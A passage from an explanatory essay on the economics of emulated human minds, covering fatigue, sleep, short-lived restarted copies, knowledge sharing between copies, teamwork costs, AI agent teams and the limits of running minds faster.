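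If fatigue is a calculation, a faithful emulation would perform the same calculation and get just as tired per subjective hour. If it is chemical, whether the emulation got tired would depend on how much chemistry the engineers modelled. A computer has no glutamate to clear away, so an emulation that left out the build-up might feel permanently rested. But engineers might have to include some of this chemistry to reproduce the rest of the brain's behaviour, and the fatigue could come with it. The effect of pay is hard to explain by exhaustion alone, which suggests that fatigue is at least partly a calculation, so an emulation would probably have at least some fatigue.

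### What an emulation would need sleep for

Sleep raises a similar question. According to one family of theories, the brain uses sleep to replay recent experiences and make the memories more durable. It may also weaken many of the synapses that grew stronger during the day, which leaves room for more learning the next day. According to another family, sleep is for cellular upkeep, such as clearing waste and repairing damage. In Technology Networks' *Mental Fatigue May Involve a Toxic Buildup of Chemicals in the Brain*, Mathias Pessiglione, one of Wiehler's co-authors, says there is good evidence that synapses get rid of glutamate during sleep, which would be an example of such upkeep.

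Work published in 2025 added to the case that sleep is for upkeep. Gero Miesenböck's group at Oxford traced the pressure to sleep in fruit flies to mitochondria, which supply a cell's energy, in a small set of neurons. In mice, Maiken Nedergaard's group found that slow pulses of the chemical noradrenaline during sleep make blood vessels contract and relax, which helps pump fluid through the brain. Researchers still dispute whether sleep speeds up the removal of waste, since a 2024 experiment in mice found that sleep slows it. These findings are compatible with the memory theories, and sleep may well serve both purposes.

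What an emulation would lose by skipping sleep depends on what sleep does. If sleep organises memories, the emulation could keep working but would get worse at learning. If sleep only maintains cells, the emulation would lose nothing, because it has no cells. It might still get sleepy, though, if the engineers had copied the circuits that detect a need for sleep. It would then have to sleep to relieve the sleepiness, even though staying awake could not damage it.

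Suppose an emulation could safely skip eight hours of sleep but still needed four hours of leisure. It would run for 16 hours to do 12 hours of work at 80 percent efficiency, so each useful hour would take 1.67 subjective hours instead of 2.5. A copy that lasts only one day can skip the night whichever theory of sleep is right, because it will never need the memories.

### Restarting a rested worker

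Carl Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, suggested that an operator could save an emulation's state regularly and find the moment when it was most productive. Whenever a short task came up, the operator would start a copy from that saved state, let it do the task, delete it, and use the hardware for the next copy. Every copy would be rested, and none would be bored, because each would be doing its first task of the day. Shulman thought this might raise productivity severalfold for tasks that take less than about an hour.

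Hanson's short-lived copies follow the same idea. In his scenario they do most of the work, and many of their tasks take a subjective hour. In the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Q&A with Robin Hanson*, he says the copies typically last a few hours.

Each copy needs to know its task. If it spends 10 minutes on a briefing and then works for an hour at its best, it runs for 70 minutes to deliver 60 useful minutes, a ratio of total to useful time of about 1.17. The table compares this with other arrangements.

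| Arrangement | Hours run | Useful hours | Hours run per useful hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| One emulation, 12 hours of work and 12 of rest | 24 | 9.6 | 2.5 |
| The same emulation without eight hours of sleep | 16 | 9.6 | 1.67 |
| A rested copy that ends after a 12-hour working day | 12 | 9.6 | 1.25 |
| A copy for a one-hour task, 10-minute briefing | 1.17 | 1 | 1.17 |
| A copy for a one-hour task, 30-minute briefing | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
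| A copy for a one-hour task, 90-minute briefing | 2.5 | 1 | 2.5 |

Going from 2.5 to 1.17 saves a factor of 2.1, near the bottom of Hanson's range of two to three. Starting from the munitions workers' 3.5 raises the saving to a factor of three. Most of the saving comes from not paying for evenings and nights, so it doesn't depend much on the assumed 80 percent.

How much this saves depends heavily on how long the briefing takes. An average person can read about 2,400 words in 10 minutes, which is enough for a routine claim but not for a complicated lawsuit. If each task needs more than 15 minutes of briefing, a copy that works all day is cheaper than a fresh copy for each task, provided it can use what it learns for one task in the next. If each briefing takes 90 minutes, the saving disappears.

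Running copies for somewhat longer would help. Wiehler and colleagues note that professional chess players typically start making mistakes from fatigue after four or five hours, and accuracy in their experiment held up for six. A copy that worked near its best for five hours after a 10-minute briefing would have a ratio of only 1.03.

The best moment to save could be hard to find. The sleep experiment suggests that an operator shouldn't rely on the emulation's own judgment of how alert it is. A simple accuracy test might also miss fatigue, since the tired participants in Wiehler's experiment still answered most questions correctly. The operator would do better to start copies from several snapshots, give them the same realistic job, and compare the results.

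For jobs that need a lot of background, Shulman proposed taking a new snapshot after the emulation has learned it. But a snapshot taken after ten hours of reading also contains the resulting tiredness. The operator would probably want to let the emulation sleep before taking the snapshot, which would also give it time to consolidate what it had read. If the whole day takes 24 subjective hours and 100 copies then do an hour's work each, the total is (24 + 100) ÷ 100, or 1.24, subjective hours per hour of work. With only ten copies it is 3.4. That is still better than having the same emulation read the file and do all ten hours of work itself, which would take about 4.9.

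### What gets lost with each copy

When a copy ends, what it learned is lost. In the comments on Caplan's review at Econlib (2016), a reader, James Oswald, asked why anyone would leave an emulated chef running after it had come up with a recipe. Hanson replied that in many jobs workers learn useful things over time about customers, tools and suppliers.

He had argued more broadly in *Shulman On Superorgs*, his response to Shulman's paper on Overcoming Bias, that if all the workers are brief copies of one central emulation, there will be much less innovation, because nobody adapts to a particular task for long. The version that is best on average may be much worse at each task than a specialist. Operators might also have no easy way to merge several specialists into one mind, a problem discussed in the next section.

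On the figures above, a worker who runs continuously costs twice as much per useful hour as a rested copy that lasts a day, so experience would have to roughly double the worker's output to make up for the difference. A manager who has spent a year getting to know a company could quite plausibly be twice as productive as on the first day.

An operator could also combine the two by running one emulation continuously, so that it keeps learning, and starting 20 copies of it each morning for the day. Together they would run for 264 hours a day and do about 202 hours of useful work, a ratio of 1.31. That is nearly as low as the ratio for short-lived copies alone, and each day's copies know everything the continuous worker has learned. This would suit a large claims office, where one person's experience is useful to everyone, but it would help 20 lawyers with different clients much less.

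Long projects, such as writing a novel or designing a complicated program, are hard to divide into one-hour shifts. Each copy could leave notes for the next. At ordinary speeds, 500 words take about 10 minutes to type and 2 to read, which would add 20 percent to a one-hour shift but only 4 percent to a five-hour one. The bigger problem is probably what the notes leave out, such as a half-formed doubt about the plot or a sense of which part of the program is fragile. Each new copy would start without any of this, whereas a person loses only some of it overnight.

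### Whether copies would agree to end

All these savings depend on copies working hard while knowing they are about to end. Many people would find that horrifying, but Shulman gave several reasons why some might accept it.

People disagree about what survival requires. Shulman cites a 2009 survey that asked philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an identical copy elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned toward the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer thought the person dies. Someone who cares mainly about psychological similarity might see deleting a copy and restarting from last night's snapshot as no worse than forgetting a drunken evening. Hanson expects emulations to think this way, and to regard a short-lived copy as a part of their life that they choose not to remember.

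The survey question is easier than the one a copy would face, because the person who steps out of the machine remembers everything, whereas nobody remembers a short-lived copy's last few hours after it ends. But some people would accept ending this way even if they thought of it as death. Shulman's example is a soldier who is willing to die for her country, and might be willing to do so many times if other copies could carry on with her life.

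Hanson adds that emulations can agree to the terms before they are copied. Each copy then remembers agreeing, and one that lasts only an hour has little time to change its mind. The operator could also test this by running the same snapshot many times on typical tasks and counting how often a copy objected. The test would be less reassuring for unusual tasks. For example, a copy that learned something important about its family might badly want to remember it.

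Motivation could be a problem even if every copy agreed. On Kurzban's theory, effort depends on the reward, and a copy with an hour left can't spend its wages. It would have to care about the work itself, or about the original and the other copies who benefit. Employers would look for people with that attitude, and competition would strongly favour such people. Caplan's prediction that employers would choose the most docile people seems more plausible for these short-lived copies than for ordinary jobs.

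Retiring copies is kinder than ending them, but it isn't free. Hanson says running retired emulations slowly is very cheap. Even at a thousandth of human speed, though, a retired copy would live through about 8.8 subjective hours in a year of outside time. That is more than seven times as long as the copy spent being briefed and doing a one-hour task, so keeping every copy in retirement would soon cost more than the method saves. Pausing and storing copies would be much cheaper, but it is unclear whether they would see this as better than ending.

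### Minds that grow inflexible

Even a well-rested emulation on working hardware might eventually become less productive. Hanson's limit of a few subjective centuries rests on the idea that brains, like other complex systems that adapt to their surroundings, become less flexible with experience. In the MIT interview he estimates a shorter useful career, perhaps one century. Nobody has lived long enough to test either figure, and part of the decline in old people comes from ageing cells, which an emulation need not have.

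At a speed-up of 1,000, an emulation experiences a subjective century in about five weeks of outside time. A firm that ran its best emulated engineer continuously at that speed would soon need a replacement.

Short-lived copies hardly age, but the snapshot they come from gets out of date. A tax lawyer saved in January knows nothing about a law passed in June, and each new copy would need a longer briefing as the changes accumulated. The operator would have to let one version keep learning and save it again from time to time. Hanson expects most emulations to be near the age of peak productivity, which he puts at 50 subjective years or more, so the operator should have decades to do this before inflexibility becomes a serious problem.

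### AI agents on long tasks

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor. It needs no sleep, and Sotala points out that AI designers may have no reason to give it boredom. It also resembles Shulman's copies, because every session starts from the same saved weights.

AI agents become less reliable as tasks get longer. The research organisation METR measures this by recording how long skilled people take to do various tasks, mostly in software, and finding the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time. In early 2025 the best model succeeded half the time on tasks of about an hour, but 80 percent of the time only on tasks of about 15 minutes. As of late 2026, leading agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

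These lengths vary widely with the kind of task. In Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI?*, Tamay Besiroglu points out that if researchers had measured chess instead, they would have concluded that AI systems of the early 1990s could handle tasks lasting hours or days. An agent that can do a day's programming may therefore fail at a much shorter task of another kind. In the legal tests described earlier, Claude Fable 5.1 met every criterion on only 19.1 percent of tasks.

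Longer tasks give an agent more chances to make a fatal mistake. If the chance is the same in each hour's worth of work, an agent that succeeds on half of all eight-hour tasks will succeed on a quarter of 16-hour tasks and about 6 percent of 32-hour ones. It will reach 99 percent only on tasks of about seven minutes or less. Real agents can notice and correct some of their mistakes, so their success rate may fall less steeply as tasks get longer.

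Unreliability therefore raises the cost of finished work, as fatigue does. An agent that succeeds half the time needs two attempts on average, which doubles the cost, and one that succeeds a quarter of the time needs four. These factors are similar in size to the emulation's 2.5, but they multiply a far lower starting price. An employer would gladly pay the extra for a program that a computer can test.

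Some work is expensive to check. If an expert needs three hours to judge whether each attempt at a merger plan is sound, the expert's time will probably cost more than the agent's. An emulation that got the plan right more often than the agent would save some of those hours. But several copies of the emulation wouldn't provide independent opinions, because they would start from the same snapshot and tend to overlook the same things.

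## How well copies could share what they know

Suppose two copies of one emulation work in different jobs for a year, and one learns patent law while the other learns insurance. Their operator can then save both and make as many patent lawyers and insurance experts as there is demand for. But a company that wants to sell insurance against patent lawsuits needs someone who knows both trades, and neither copy does. The lawyer would have to learn insurance as anyone else would, from books, practice and conversations with the other copy.

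Teaching one copy a second field is cheap if the combination stays useful for a long time. An emulated lawyer can spend another year learning insurance, and the operator can then take a new snapshot and spread the cost of that year over all later copies.

Human reading speed becomes a handicap when many copies learn different things at once. If 1,000 copies each wrote a 500-word note about what they learned today, one emulation would need 35 subjective hours to read them all. An emulation could also learn only a limited number of trades itself. At one a year, it could learn about 100 during a useful career, by Hanson's shorter estimate of how long that lasts, and by the end it would have forgotten much of what it learned first.

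### How much people can say in a second

Coupé, Oh and colleagues (2019), in *Different languages, similar encoding efficiency*, measured how fast speech carries information in 17 languages from Europe and Asia. They recorded 170 adults reading 15 short texts in their native languages and counted syllables per second, leaving out the longer pauses. The texts had the same meaning in every language. They used separate collections of written text to estimate how hard each syllable is to guess from the one before it in the same word.

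The estimates ranged from 4.8 bits per syllable in Basque to 8.0 in Vietnamese. People speak faster in languages whose syllables carry less information, so the languages differed much less in bits per second. The average was 39 bits per second, with a standard deviation of about 5.

This is probably more than a listener learns, because listeners can use the whole conversation to guess what comes next. Zheng and Meister's figure of one bit per English character gives about 15 bits a second at the usual speed of reading aloud. The speakers had also practised the texts, whereas someone explaining a trade has to work out what to say. Even at 39 bits a second, talking nonstop for a 2,000-hour working year would convey only about 35 megabytes.

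Copies can convey more with each bit than strangers can. Sotala points out that people attach words to their own concepts and misunderstand each other when those concepts differ. Two new copies have the same concepts and memories. If they share a million memories, one can tell the other which memory it means with 20 bits, or about half a second of speech. "It's the Leeds lease again" could remind a copy of a week's negotiation that a stranger would need an hour to understand.

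This advantage fades because the copies mostly need to tell each other about the time since they separated, and they share no memories of it. They also come to use words differently. The patent lawyer uses "claim" to mean a sentence that defines what an invention covers, while the insurance expert uses it to mean a request for payment. Each would still know how the other likes to have things explained, which few teachers know about their students.

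Sometimes one copy needs only the other's verdict. Hanson imagines two emulations, an insurance expert and a lawyer, each sending a short-lived copy into a sealed "safe" that lets out a single bit. The expert's copy could spend five hours explaining a risk to the lawyer's copy, which would judge it by the lawyer's own standards and send out a yes or no. This would take ten subjective hours in total, and the lawyer outside would still know nothing about insurance.

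### How identical networks pool what they learn

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, thinks computers can share knowledge far better than brains can. In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* (2023), he writes that thousands of identical digital agents can study different data and pool the results by averaging the changes in their weights. A system that depends on the quirks of its own hardware, as a brain does, can pass on knowledge only by getting a student to imitate its outputs, which he calls "a slow and painful process".

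According to a Stellar Moments summary of a Geoffrey Hinton lecture, a sentence transfers roughly 100 bits between people, while two digital agents can share a billion. Hinton says in an interview quoted in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage* that copies with a trillion connections would exchange on the order of a trillion bits.

Developers use this method, called weight sharing, to train large models. Suppose four machines hold the same network. Each processes a different batch of text and calculates how much every weight should change to reduce the error. For one particular weight, the four answers might be +4, +2, −1 and +3 millionths. The average is +2, so all four machines raise that weight by 2 millionths. They do the same for every other weight, which leaves the four networks identical and ready for the next batches. In general,

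new weights = old weights + (change 1 + change 2 + … + change *n*) ÷ *n*

If the batches are the same size and the machines use the simplest training rule, the result is the same as if one machine had processed all the batches together. Each copy therefore benefits from text that only the others have processed.

Averaging works only if each weight does the same job in every copy. When two networks start from different random weights, a connection that helps one recognise dates may help the other recognise names, and their average may be useless for both tasks. Brendan McMahan and colleagues demonstrated this in 2016 with small networks that learned to read handwritten digits, each from its own 600 images. The average of two networks had a lower error than either if they had started from the same random weights, but a much higher error than both if they had started from different ones.

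Hinton's numbers overstate the gap between weight sharing and speech. At 39 bits a second, a trillion bits would take about 800 years to say, but most of those bits are not knowledge. In *Deep Gradient Compression* (2017), Yujun Lin, Song Han and colleagues found that 99.9 percent of the data machines exchanged during training was redundant, and they compressed it by a factor of 270 to 600 without losing accuracy. Their networks were far smaller than today's, but if a factor of 600 still applied, a trillion bits would shrink to 1.7 billion, which would still take more than a year of nonstop talking.

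### Whether emulations could do the same

Hinton's contrast between computers and brains is not enough to determine what emulations could do, because emulations are digital too. An operator could read the strength of every emulated synapse exactly. Two copies of a snapshot would also start with the same neurons and wiring, like McMahan's networks that started from the same weights.

The closest evidence comes from *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, a 2022 paper by Gabriel Ilharco and colleagues. They trained separate copies of one image-recognition model on different tasks and recorded how each copy's weights changed. They then scaled these changes and added them to the original model. Models that combined two tasks kept about 99 percent of the specialised copies' accuracy on average, and a model that combined all eight kept about 91 percent. Doing the same with the two emulations would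 mean adding the changes from both the lawyer's year and the insurance expert's year to the original snapshot.

A year of work would probably be much harder to combine than some extra training on road signs and satellite photos. Brains grow new synapses and lose old ones, so many synapses would exist in only one of the copies. The copies might also store different memories in the same place. Experiments on mice suggest that a new memory tends to form in whichever neurons are most excitable at the time, and two copies fresh from one snapshot would have the same excitable neurons. Adding their changes together could blur both memories. Even if the merge worked perfectly, the resulting emulation would remember being in two places at the same time.

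An operator could try to avoid these problems by averaging the copies every few subjective minutes, before they diverged much, but nobody knows whether changes in a brain can be averaged usefully. When an artificial neural network is trained, each weight changes in the direction that reduces a measured error, so averaging small changes from different copies tends to reduce the error too. Synapses change according to chemical rules that researchers only partly understand, and averaging two copies may leave the new memories of each too weak to use.

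Sotala suggests that digital minds could instead share skills as self-contained modules, but adds that this depends on how far a skill can be separated from the rest of the mind. Knowledge of patent law, for example, depends on language, general knowledge and memories of particular cases, so engineers might not be able to extract it separately.

Shulman describes an alternative that needs no merging. An operator could teach thousands or millions of copies by different methods, test them, and use the best performers as the template for the next generation. This would probably produce excellent training courses, but anything that only the other copies had learned would be lost.

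### Reading and joining minds

Emulations might also share thoughts directly. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson suggests they could read the surface of each other's minds by putting matching brain areas into matching states of activity. The lawyer might then see the diagram the insurance expert was picturing, or feel the expert's unease about a client. This would be easiest between recent copies, whose brain areas match almost perfectly. But it would transfer only the few chunks in the expert's mind at that moment, and the lawyer would still lack the year of experience that made them meaningful.

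*Coalescing Minds* (Sotala and Valpola, 2012) suggests a more ambitious approach, connecting two brains as closely as the two halves of one brain so that each person's knowledge becomes available to both. In the paper's example, a phenomenon in economics may resemble one in physics in a way that only someone with deep knowledge of both fields would notice. An economist and a physicist could explain their fields to each other, but they would first have to suspect that there was something worth explaining. If their brains were joined, they might notice the resemblance with little effort.

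The halves of a human brain communicate through 200 to 250 million nerve fibres, and Sotala and Valpola think that joining two brains would take at least millions of connections. Surgeons can implant only a tiny fraction of that number. Emulations running on the same computer would not need surgery, because a link between a neuron in one brain and a neuron in another is just another entry in the software.

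The link would take time to work because each brain would have to learn what the other's signals meant. Sotala and Valpola expect a living brain and an artificial extension of it to need at least days, and more likely months or years, to do this. Recent copies of one person might learn faster because their signals would already mean much the same thing.

Joining brains could also be expensive. Sotala and Valpola think that directly connected brains would probably share one focus of attention. The operator would then pay for two brains but get one train of thought, a handicap of 2 compared with letting them work separately. That might be worth it for an invention that needed both minds, but not for routine claims. If someone later cut the connection, each mind might lose access to what the other knew.

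Sotala and Valpola also describe a version with several trains of thought that share one set of synapses, so that each can use what the others learn. This would give emulations something very close to weight sharing. This version assumes that engineers could keep the trains of thought from interfering with each other, which biological brains apparently can't do.

Nobody knows how to join two minds so that the result stays sane and functional. Operators could experiment on willing copies and delete the failures, which would make the research faster but disturbing. Some emulations would refuse to merge because they wanted to remain themselves. Others would have secrets to keep, so lawyers on opposite sides of a lawsuit, for example, could hardly merge.

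### What teamwork costs

Copies that don't merge have to talk to combine their knowledge. A team of *n* people has *n*(*n* − 1) ÷ 2 pairs, so ten people have 45 pairs and 100 people have 4,950. Suppose each pair needs to talk for ten minutes a week and everyone works 40 hours a week.

| Team size | Pairs | Hours of talk per person | Hours left for other work, whole team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 1.5 | 385 |
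| 50 | 1,225 | 8.2 | 1,592 |
| 120 | 7,140 | 19.8 | 2,420 |
| 200 | 19,900 | 33.2 | 1,367 |

In this example, adding people beyond about 120 reduces the total work done. Real organisations avoid this by dividing people into groups. If 100 people form ten groups of ten, and only the group leaders talk to other groups, the number of pairs who talk falls from 4,950 to 495. But a discovery in one group then reaches another only if two leaders both see why it matters.

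Fred Brooks, who managed the development of a large operating system at IBM, wrote in 1975 that adding people to a late software project makes it later. This became known as Brooks's law. One reason is that a larger team has more pairs of people who may need to communicate. Another is that experienced members have to stop work to train the newcomers.

Copying removes most of the second problem. A newcomer copied from someone who has been on the project for a year already knows the program and everyone on the team. Hanson expects operators to copy whole teams as well. A company could find ten people who work well together and start 1,000 copies of the team, each with its own set of insurance claims. Copying helps much less if all 10,000 people have to work on one program, because they still have to keep track of each other's changes.

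Hanson expects teams to mix people with different information and ways of thinking, and thinks that having only one copy of a person in each social setting avoids complications. Teammates would therefore not usually be copies of each other, and the advantages of talking to someone who shares your memories would apply mainly between copies on different teams.

### Whether shared motives would help

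Organisations also spend a lot making sure people do what they are supposed to. They check expense claims, write contracts, and pay bonuses so that workers have a reason to care about the firm's results. Shulman argues that copies could avoid much of this cost. All copies of a snapshot start with the same motives, which an operator could test thoroughly by putting some copies in staged situations and watching how they behave. If the copies agree to end before experience changes them, their motives will stay the same, and they can cooperate even where no law requires them to.

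In one of Shulman's examples, a firm spends a fortune training an emulation and has to earn the money back. If the improved copies sell further copies of themselves, wages fall and the profit disappears. Patents might prevent this but would require a lot of enforcement. Copies that all wanted the firm to succeed would choose not to sell further copies.

On Overcoming Bias, Hanson replied that people with identical values can still coordinate badly. Two loyal copies might offer the same supplier different prices because neither knew about the other's meeting. Evolution and human organisations have both produced strong loyalty in small groups and much less in large ones, which suggests that loyalty is hard to maintain in large groups. He also thought that human minds already suit loyal teams quite well, so making them more loyal might reduce some other ability, such as mental agility.

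Hanson added that contracts and property rights would provide most of the same gains. Emulations would need these anyway, to protect themselves from copies of other people, and extending them to copies of the same person would cost little. He accepted that workers copied from one trained emulation would coordinate a bit better than others.

Shulman is probably right that loyal copies would reduce the costs of cheating and supervision, but this does little to help copies share knowledge. His copies stay loyal because they end before they change much, which also limits how much they can learn. Copies that have lived apart for a year would have the most to tell each other, but an operator would also have the least reason to assume that their motives still matched.

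Shared motives would not give emulations much of an advantage over AI. All instances of a language model have the same initial weights, so they also start with the same tendencies, good or bad.

### How well teams of AI agents work

A language model's weights normally stay fixed once it is in use, so AI agents working together can't pool what they learn by averaging their weights. They mostly send each other text, as people do.

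AI agents can share text much more cheaply than emulations could. If 100 agents each wrote a 1,000-token report and then read all 100 reports, they would read 10 million tokens, which would cost about $17 at the V4-Pro price. A hundred emulations would need about 525 subjective hours in total to read the same reports.

Being able to read at low cost does not guarantee good teamwork, as experiments from 2025 show. Anthropic reported in *How we built our multi-agent research system* that a lead agent with several assistants scored 90 percent higher than a single agent on the company's own research test. One task was to list the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500 share index. The team succeeded by dividing up the companies, while the single agent searched slowly and failed.

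The team was also expensive. Agents typically used about 4 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and teams about 15 times as many. Early versions of the system sometimes started 50 assistants for a simple question. On a separate test of web research, the number of tokens used explained 80 percent of the variation in performance, so teams may have done better largely because they read more, and only partly because they cooperated.

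Yubin Kim and colleagues made a stricter comparison in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, published in December 2025. They tested 180 combinations of models, tasks and team designs, giving teams and single agents the same tools and token budgets. On financial analysis, which is easy to divide, a team with a central coordinator did about 81 percent better than a single agent. On a planning task in which every step changed what was possible next, every kind of team did 39 to 70 percent worse than a single agent. Errors also spread more in teams whose members worked separately and unchecked than in teams with a coordinator.

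Teams can also fail because information does not reach the agent that needs it. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Mert Cemri and colleagues examined several popular open-source systems, which failed on 41 to 87 percent of their test tasks. Roughly a third of the problems they identified arose between agents. In one case, an agent knew that a login required a phone number as the username but did not tell the agent in charge, which kept trying the wrong username and never asked.

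Many of these systems ran on models now well out of date, so current agents probably fail less often. The difference between tasks is more likely to last, because it depends on how much each part of the work affects the others. Emulated teams would face the same difficulty. They might handle it better, since people have a lifetime of practice at noticing when a colleague needs to know something, but each message would cost far more.

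AI developers can also pool experience more slowly, by collecting records of work from a million conversations and training the next model on them, which benefits every instance. This takes weeks or months, and many business customers do not allow developers to use their data. An emulation company could do something similar by having one copy study all the others' notes and then taking a new snapshot of it. In 500 subjective hours, that copy would read about 14,000 notes of 500 words each, or two weeks' worth from 1,000 workers.

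## How far running faster makes up for the limits

At 1,000 times human speed, a copy that needs 500 subjective hours to read its colleagues' notes would finish in half an hour of outside time, reading 238,000 words a minute. Measured this way, a big enough speed-up overcomes any rate limit. Sotala points out that even a mind running 10 percent faster than its rivals gains more than an extra month every year.

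Running an emulation faster doesn't enlarge its working memory and, on Hanson's assumption, doesn't make a subjective hour any cheaper. What a buyer gains is also limited because the rest of the world doesn't speed up and because computers may not be able to run a brain very fast.

### Amdahl's law for a worker

In 1967 the computer architect Gene Amdahl worked out how much faster a program runs when extra processors speed up only part of it. The same reasoning applies to a worker when an experiment, a machine or a slower colleague determines how long part of the job takes.

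Suppose a job takes *T* hours at human speed, and a share *w* of that time is externally paced. A speed-up of *s* leaves those *wT* hours as they were and cuts the other (1 − *w*)*T* hours to (1 − *w*)*T*/*s*. Dividing the old total by the new one gives

overall gain = 1 ÷ (*w* + (1 − *w*)/*s*)

If 10 percent of the work in a 40-hour week is externally paced, a speed-up of 1,000 shrinks the worker's own 36 hours to about two minutes but leaves the other four hours unchanged. The week's work then takes 4.04 hours, a gain of about 9.9 times. At a speed-up of 5, it takes 4 + 7.2 = 11.2 hours, a gain of about 3.6 times. The gain can't exceed 1/*w*, where *w* is the externally paced share of the work, so the limit here is 10.

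The formula assumes that the worker does nothing useful while waiting. A scientist with ten experiments under way could think about one while the other nine ran. That would get more projects done each year, but it would need ten sets of equipment and wouldn't finish any one project sooner.

A fast worker could also use the extra time to do the job better. Sotala cites John Gustafson's 1988 observation that people with more processors tend to take on larger problems instead of solving the same ones sooner. An emulated scientist at 1,000 times human speed could spend a subjective year designing an experiment while less than nine hours passed outside. If the better design replaced three ordinary experiments, the externally paced part of the project would also take less time. But at the forecasters' central price of $5,300 per subjective hour, 2,000 hours of design work would cost about $11 million.

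### A scientist, a programmer and a negotiator

Good measurements of *w* for particular jobs are hard to find, so the shares in this table are only illustrative.

| Worker | Externally paced share | Gain at 5 times human speed | Gain at 1,000 times | Highest possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematician | 1% | 4.8 | 91 | 100 |
| Programmer | 10% | 3.6 | 9.9 | 10 |
| Laboratory scientist | 50% | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2 |
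| Negotiator dealing with ordinary humans | 70% | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

An emulated scientist has to wait for cells to grow and instruments to finish their runs. At a speed-up of 1,000, a neuron culture that takes two months to mature would take 167 subjective years, so the operator would have to pause the emulation.

A programmer emulated at a thousand times human speed would spend most of the time waiting for computers. A ten-minute test of a program would last about a subjective week. A processor that performs three billion steps a second would manage only three million per subjective second, roughly like a home computer of the early 1980s. Hanson therefore expects fast emulations to favour software that does many things in parallel over programs whose steps have to run one after another.

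The negotiator's counterparts talk and think at human speed. If one of them pauses for two seconds, the emulation has 33 subjective minutes to think, long enough to reread nearly 8,000 words of the file. So a speed-up could make its replies much better without producing an agreement much sooner. It would also make listening tedious, since a ten-second remark would last almost three subjective hours. The operator would probably slow the emulation down while others spoke.

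Waiting can be very expensive if the operator doesn't pause the emulation. In the 40-hour week example, an emulation that kept running at 1,000 times human speed through its four hours of waiting would live through about 4,000 subjective hours to do 36 hours of work. Each useful hour would cost 112 times as much as a subjective hour, far more than the earlier handicap of 2.5. Pausing the emulation avoids this cost, but its hardware is then idle more than 99 percent of the time unless about 110 emulations take turns on it, and each turn would mean loading the state of an entire brain.

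The externally paced share of the work also depends on how fast the other participants are. If the negotiator's counterpart were an emulation running at the same speed, almost none of the talking would be externally paced. Fast emulations would therefore have a strong reason to work mainly with one another.

### Living at 1,000 times human speed

Hanson expects 1,000 times human speed to be typical for working emulations, and describes what it would be like. One consequence is that they would have to live close together. People can converse comfortably as long as signal delays are shorter than their reaction times. If that means about a tenth of a second, an emulation at a speed-up of 1,000 needs its answer within a tenth of a millisecond of outside time. Light travels 30 kilometres in that time, so the other person can be at most 15 kilometres away:

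greatest distance = 15,000 km ÷ speed-up

The limit is 3,000 kilometres at a speed-up of 5 and 15 metres at a speed-up of a million. Signals in optical fibre travel about a third more slowly than light in a vacuum, so the real distances would be shorter. An emulation in London running at 1,000 times human speed would wait at least 37 subjective seconds for a reply from New York.

Hanson therefore expects emulations to crowd into a few dense cities. He also thinks emulation speeds would fall into clumps, each about eight times as fast as the one below it. Different parts of a city, he suggests, might suit different speeds.

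A fast emulation would find a human-sized robot body almost unusable. Moving a hand across a desk takes about half a second, or more than eight subjective minutes at a speed-up of 1,000. Smaller limbs can move back and forth faster, and Hanson estimates that a body suited to this speed would be about a millimetre tall. Such a body might be good for repairing tiny machines, but it couldn't open a door or lift a patient. Emulations that worked with ordinary objects would have to run at close to human speed.

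Hanson thinks managers and programmers would have the most reason to run fast. A fast manager could coordinate more tasks and supervise more people. By Amdahl's law, though, running faster would shorten only the work a manager does alone, such as reading reports and making decisions. Meetings with slower staff would still take as long as before unless the staff sped up too, which Hanson thinks emulations could do temporarily.

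The case for fast programmers is stronger, because one fast mind can replace a team. In the earlier example, 120 people who each had to talk to all the others had only 2,420 hours a week left for other work. A single emulation running at 120 times human speed would have 4,800 working hours a week and no colleagues to brief. So speed can partly make up for the difficulty of passing knowledge between minds, as long as one person can learn everything the project requires. Hanson imagines very fast individuals spending their whole subjective lives on one software system. At 120 times human speed, a subjective century would take ten months of calendar time.

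Hanson doesn't think speed alone would make the economy grow much faster. If hardware costs rise in proportion to speed, one emulation at 1,000 times human speed costs about as much as 1,000 emulations at human speed and does about the same amount of thinking. He expects rapid growth mainly because factories could make new workers as quickly as they make other equipment.

### Why the first emulations might be only five times faster

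A detailed brain simulation recalculates the state of every neuron for each tenth of a millisecond of brain time, or 10,000 times per subjective second. A neuron on one chip may receive a signal from a neuron on another, so in a simple design every chip has to finish its step and pass on the results before any chip can start the next. At a speed-up of *s*, the whole system has 100/*s* microseconds for each step.

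With current hardware, a human emulation would probably need roughly 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, mainly because fewer chips couldn't hold the state of all its synapses in memory. Each chip would simulate about 4.3 million neurons, and updating them would take about 11 microseconds per step. The rest of each step has to cover the synapses and the messages between chips.

| Speed-up | Time for each step | Left after updating the neurons |
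|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 microseconds | 89 microseconds |
| 5 | 20 microseconds | 9 microseconds |
| 10 | 10 microseconds | None |
| 100 | 1 microsecond | None |

Five times human speed looks achievable on these figures, but ten times does not. At 100 times, the whole step would last about as long as one message takes to cross the network and return. Even five times may be optimistic for the first attempts, since it is 600 times faster than the Fudan simulation, which used simpler neurons.

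An operator could buy more chips and give each one fewer neurons. With 200,000 chips, the update would take about 1.1 microseconds, and a speed-up of 20 would leave nearly 4 microseconds for everything else. If that were enough, the emulation would run four times as fast on ten times the hardware, and each subjective hour would cost 2.5 times as much.

Below the speed ceiling, running an emulation faster lowers the cost of each subjective hour. The operator needs the same 20,000 chips to hold the brain in memory whether it runs at human speed or five times that speed. At $2 per chip per hour, the chips cost $40,000 an hour, so a subjective hour costs $40,000 at human speed and $8,000 at the higher speed. Hanson's rule that costs rise in proportion to speed would therefore underestimate the cost of both slow and fast emulations on such a machine. The lowest price per subjective hour would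 be somewhere near the ceiling.

### What specialised hardware could change

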